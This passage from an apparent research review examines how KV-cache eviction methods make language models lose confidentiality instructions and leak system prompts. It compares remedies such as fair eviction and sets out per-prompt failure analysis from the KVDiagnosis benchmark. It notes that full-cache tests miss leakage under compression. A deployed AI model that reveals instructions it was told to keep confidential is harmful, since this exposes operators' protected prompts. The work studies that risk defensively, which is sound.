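Each remedy's score is the average of its gain in task accuracy and its reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a remedy that reduced leakage by 0.40 and left accuracy unchanged would score 0.20. The table gives averages over four eviction levels, from 40 to 70 percent.

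| Method | Llama, phrase protected | Qwen, phrase protected | Llama, fair eviction | Qwen, fair eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| KNorm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Every score is positive, but in 5 of the 20 cases the reported spread is larger than the gain. When the range is widened to include milder eviction, fair eviction made KNorm slightly worse on Qwen (−0.007).

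StreamingLLM gives the clearest evidence that uneven eviction caused the leaks. It does not score tokens, so its fair version changes only how the budget is divided, yet it had the largest gain. The fair versions of SnapKV, H2O and TOVA also change the scoring, because they rank each instruction's entries using only queries from that instruction, so their gains could come from either change.

The leakage measure may also overstate how much fair eviction improves confidentiality. Fair eviction usually keeps less of the task instruction, and a model may need more of an instruction's entries to repeat it word for word than to follow it. Some of the fall in leakage could therefore occur because the model is less able to repeat the instruction, rather than because it is better at keeping it confidential. Counting refusals would distinguish between these explanations.

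Chen and colleagues also tried ways of dividing the budget that fell between the ordinary and fair divisions. They counted the eviction levels at which no other division beat a given one on both leakage and accuracy. For StreamingLLM with the confidentiality instruction first, the count was 2 of 10 for the ordinary division and 7 for the fair one. With the order reversed, the counts were 7 and 8, so the fair division matters mainly when the instruction at risk comes first.

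The pattern also appeared in longer prompts from a LongBench task in which the model classifies questions from examples. It was clear at 1,000 to 2,000 words and weaker at 2,000 to 3,000. Above 3,000 words, the confidentiality instruction failed even with the full cache, so leakage at that length is not evidence about eviction's effects.

### What a lost instruction reveals about the full cache

The model followed confidentiality instructions with little or no eviction, and removing their cache entries changed its behaviour. Someone who saw only the compressed model might miss this and conclude that it disregards such instructions. An instruction that a model ignores under eviction may therefore be one that it used with the full cache.

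The change in behaviour could come from general disruption rather than from the loss of that instruction. Geh, Chen and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* that errors from redistributed attention pass into later layers and tokens, so a model with a reduced cache performs a different computation from the start. But the remedies evict just as many entries and still reduce leakage, which is evidence that disruption is not the whole explanation. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen tokens from the confidentiality instruction in the cache, instead of the protected phrase, would help show how much that phrase matters.

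Behaviour under compression is therefore poor evidence of how the model behaves with a full cache, and vice versa. A developer who tests a model with the full cache but releases it with a compressed one has not tested the behaviour users will see.

### Pairing each answer with a full-cache run

Chen and colleagues mostly report averages over a class of instructions, which do not show which prompts the model failed on because of eviction. In KVDiagnosis, Qiu and colleagues recorded such failures individually for questions about long texts.

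The benchmark has 2,600 prompts: 1,100 from RULER at each of two lengths, and 200 each from Qasper and HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B answered each prompt once with the full cache and then once under each of the 23 compression settings, with the same wording and scoring. The researchers completed all 59,800 compressed runs before picking out the 12,520 in which an answer had changed from right to wrong.

Different methods fail on different prompts, so testing a second method only on the prompts that the first one failed would miss any that only the second one fails.

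The table compares four methods at their mildest setting on RULER texts of 8,000 tokens. With the full cache, the model scored 97.1 and got 968 prompts entirely right. KeyDiff ranks entries by the similarity of their keys, and ThinK keeps every entry but removes a quarter of each key's components.

| Method | Average score | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| TOVA | 96.9 | 12 |
| SnapKV | 96.6 | 24 |
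| KeyDiff | 96.6 | 52 |
| ThinK | 97.7 | 21 |

SnapKV and KeyDiff have the same average score, but KeyDiff broke more than twice as many correct answers. ThinK scored higher than the full cache even though it broke 21 correct answers, because partial credit and improvements on other prompts made up for the losses.

SnapKV and TOVA can have similar average scores while failing on mostly different questions. On HotpotQA with 25 percent of the cache, SnapKV scored 63.0 and TOVA 65.5. Of the 148 answers that had been correct, SnapKV lost 22 and TOVA lost 17. The reported overlap of 0.22 (shared failures divided by all distinct failures) implies that they shared only 7 of these failures, compared with the two or three expected by chance if the failures were unrelated. Across the four tests and three budgets, the overlap exceeded 0.385 only once, reaching 0.70 on Qasper with 25 percent of the cache.

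The pairing also exposed a software error. PyramidKV, which is supposed to give different layers different budgets, matched SnapKV's output in all 7,800 comparisons. The researchers found that their tracking code had bypassed PyramidKV's rule for dividing the budget, so they excluded the PyramidKV results. If they had compared only averages, they could have mistaken the error for a tie between the two methods.

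### What the measurements explain

For each failure, Qiu and colleagues recorded how much of the supporting evidence remained, how much less likely the correct answer had become, and how much attention the evidence received compared with the full-cache run. They identified the evidence using RULER's known answers and the passages that Qasper and HotpotQA mark as relevant.

They measured a passage's coverage as the share of heads, across all layers, that kept at least half of its tokens. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' Global Eviction Ratio instead treats a token as available if even one head kept it. The table breaks down the failures.

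| Pattern | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Coverage below 50 percent | 40.3% |
| Coverage between 50 and 90 percent | 22.9% |
| All entries kept but altered, correct answer much less likely | 17.0% |
| More than one pattern | 12.4% |
| Evidence kept, predictions almost unchanged | 3.2% |
| No pattern | 3.2% |
| Evidence kept, but with less than half of its usual attention | 0.8% |
| Coverage of at least 90 percent, correct answer much less likely | 0.2% |

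The third row comes from ThinK and quantization, which change the stored numbers without deleting entries. When ThinK removed half of each key's components, all 951 previously correct answers on the longer RULER texts became wrong, so an entry can remain in the cache and still be useless.

Missing evidence is the most common pattern, but successful runs lose evidence too, so the pattern alone doesn't show that missing evidence caused the failures. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared the failures with 4,936 runs in which the compressed model stayed correct. When a failure was compared with a success, the failure had lower coverage about 75 percent of the time and a larger loss of attention to the evidence about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

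Changes in the correct answer's probability did slightly better, at about 85 percent. But they explain less, because a fall in that probability is almost the same thing as the failure.

The table probably undercounts failures of attention. The researchers could measure attention for only 56 percent of failures, and they put any failure that also fit another pattern in the mixed row. In one case, KeyDiff kept 96 percent of the evidence for a long identifier, but that evidence received only 1.5 percent of the attention it received with the full cache, and the model copied the identifier with three wrong characters. The boost in attention repaired 29 percent of such failures and spoiled only 3 of 92 answers that had survived compression. This makes it more likely that the low attention was part of the cause.

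The results for coverage also held in Falcon3-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Across six eviction methods at three budgets, coverage in these models' failures correlated with coverage in Qwen3-8B's failures at 0.97 and 0.96, respectively. The damage from quantization varied much more between models.

*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) uses the comparison with the full cache to guarantee an upper limit on the share of requests whose results get worse under eviction. Such a limit depends on which requests users make. If one request in a thousand is for the system prompt, a limit of 1 percent would hold even if the confidentiality instruction failed every time.
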